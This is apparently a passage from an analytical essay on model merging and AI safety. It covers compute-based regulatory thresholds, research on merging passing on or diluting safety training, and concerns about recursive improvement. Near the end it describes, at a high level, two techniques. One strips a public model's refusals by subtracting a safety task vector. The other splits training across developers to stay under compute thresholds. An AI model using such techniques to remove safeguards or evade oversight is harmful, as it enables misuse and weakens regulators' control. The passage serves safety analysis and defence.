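backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the compute figures bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. In a reply, Vladimir_Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

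Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That threshold would cover more Claude models, but it still wouldn't cover a merge of two models like those in the example above, whose entire training history totals less than 10²⁴ FLOP if the base is counted once. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also wants regulators to consider what models can do. Capability tests would work as well on a merged model as on any other.

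None of this is evidence that merging can replace training. Kaplan says that developers can now train a capable model with less compute. This affects merging only indirectly, by giving people who merge models better seed models if developers release the weights.

### What merging does to safety training

There is better evidence for a more limited risk, that merging weakens safety training or spreads unsafe behaviour. Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Merging such a model with one that lacks this training dilutes the change the training made to the weights. Because behaviour isn't linear in the weights, a model with half the change might refuse almost as often as before or hardly at all.

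Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, evaluated several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment as well as expertise, so one unsafe parent can produce an unsafe merge. They propose treating safety as one more skill to optimise. They generate synthetic data about safety and about the specialist models' subjects, then use both sets to choose the merging coefficients. They report that the resulting models do well on both safety and the specialist subjects.

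Iterative merging makes the choice of tests more important, because selection can discard whatever the tests don't measure. None of the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. Hu and colleagues' greedy loop soon discarded Instruct, one of its seed models. If Instruct had been the only seed with safety training, the loop would have lost that training, and none of its scores would have shown the loss.

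*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that blending instruction-tuned models back towards their base models made their behaviour less safe but didn't noticeably add to what they knew. The experiment used Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, safety scores fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base models' own scores, at roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, barely changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

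A blend of a tuned model and its base could keep much of the tuned model's skill at following instructions but lose its refusals, which would make it more useful than the base to someone planning harm. This possibility undermines the paper's argument that any such blend is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The argument also doesn't cover merges of two specialists, since each may have learned something that the base doesn't know.

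Merging can also protect safety if one of the parent models is safe. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) blends a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning on a new task. This scales down the task vector, so the blend keeps only part of the change that damaged the model's safety. The paper reports that this reduces the loss of safety while improving performance on the new task. The method needs no extra safety data, which is useful because developers rarely release the high-quality data they used for the original safety training.

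*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* presents MergeAlign, a method for specialist models that have already lost some of their safety training. It blends the specialist model's task vector with an "alignment vector". For versions of Llama 3 specialised in medicine and finance, the paper reports much better alignment with little or no loss on tests of those subjects. SafeMERGE, which Song and Zheng describe in their survey, merges only selected layers to preserve a fine-tuned model's safety.

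Song and Zheng also warn that subtracting the task vector for safety training from a safety-tuned model can recover a version without its safeguards. This may also make the model less fluent and worse at its tasks, as aggressive subtraction often does when used to remove bias. An attacker needs only a suitable safety vector and a model whose weights are public, not repeated merging or a large training run.

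Anyone releasing a merged model should therefore test its safety directly, because its parents' results don't establish that it is safe. In a repeated merging loop, every round of selection should include safety tests, and a model should have to reach a minimum safety score before it can become a parent. If the safety score were instead averaged with the others, a large gain in mathematics could offset a loss of safety.

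### Observations that should raise concern

The case for concern would become much stronger if a closed pool produced new abilities repeatedly, not just in one surprising merge. For example, models from rounds 5, 10 and 15 might each solve a kind of problem that every earlier model had failed.

They would also need fresh questions, many attempts by the earlier models and a comparison with a one-step merge of the original seeds. A model with a 3% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 95% of the time, so 100 failures suggest a model's chance is below 3%.

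Dangerous abilities warrant concern sooner than other abilities, because a single successful merge could do harm even if improvement then stopped. A merged model that clearly beat all its parents at hacking, or on a test of hazardous knowledge, would deserve attention after one round. The flat WMDP scores are only mildly reassuring, because they come from merging models with their own base models, which offers little new to combine.

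Sustained growth is more plausible if developers combine merging, which takes little compute, with automated task creation and training. AC/DC already merges models while another model writes new tasks, and other systems train models between merges. A system that did all of this, with reliable checks on the answers, would avoid the main limits of a closed pool, because training can add capabilities that recombining existing models can't. Sakana AI believes recursive self-improvement is achievable with modest computing resources, although its programme doesn't rely mainly on merging.

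It would be worrying if a system that repeatedly merges models kept improving on tests it never used for selection, without help from a stronger outside model. It would be more worrying if the improved models also became better at writing useful tasks and checking the answers, because the supply of tasks would then no longer depend on a fixed model.

Developers could spread this kind of training over many small modifications. Suppose nine developers work on a model in turn, and each adds 30% to the total training compute of the version they receive. None of them adds more than a third, but the final model has had 1.3⁹ ≈ 10.6 times as much training compute as the original. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold counts cumulative compute, so it could still apply, but the last developer would have to know what the other eight had done. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* estimates that over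 60% of the links between models on Hugging Face are undocumented.
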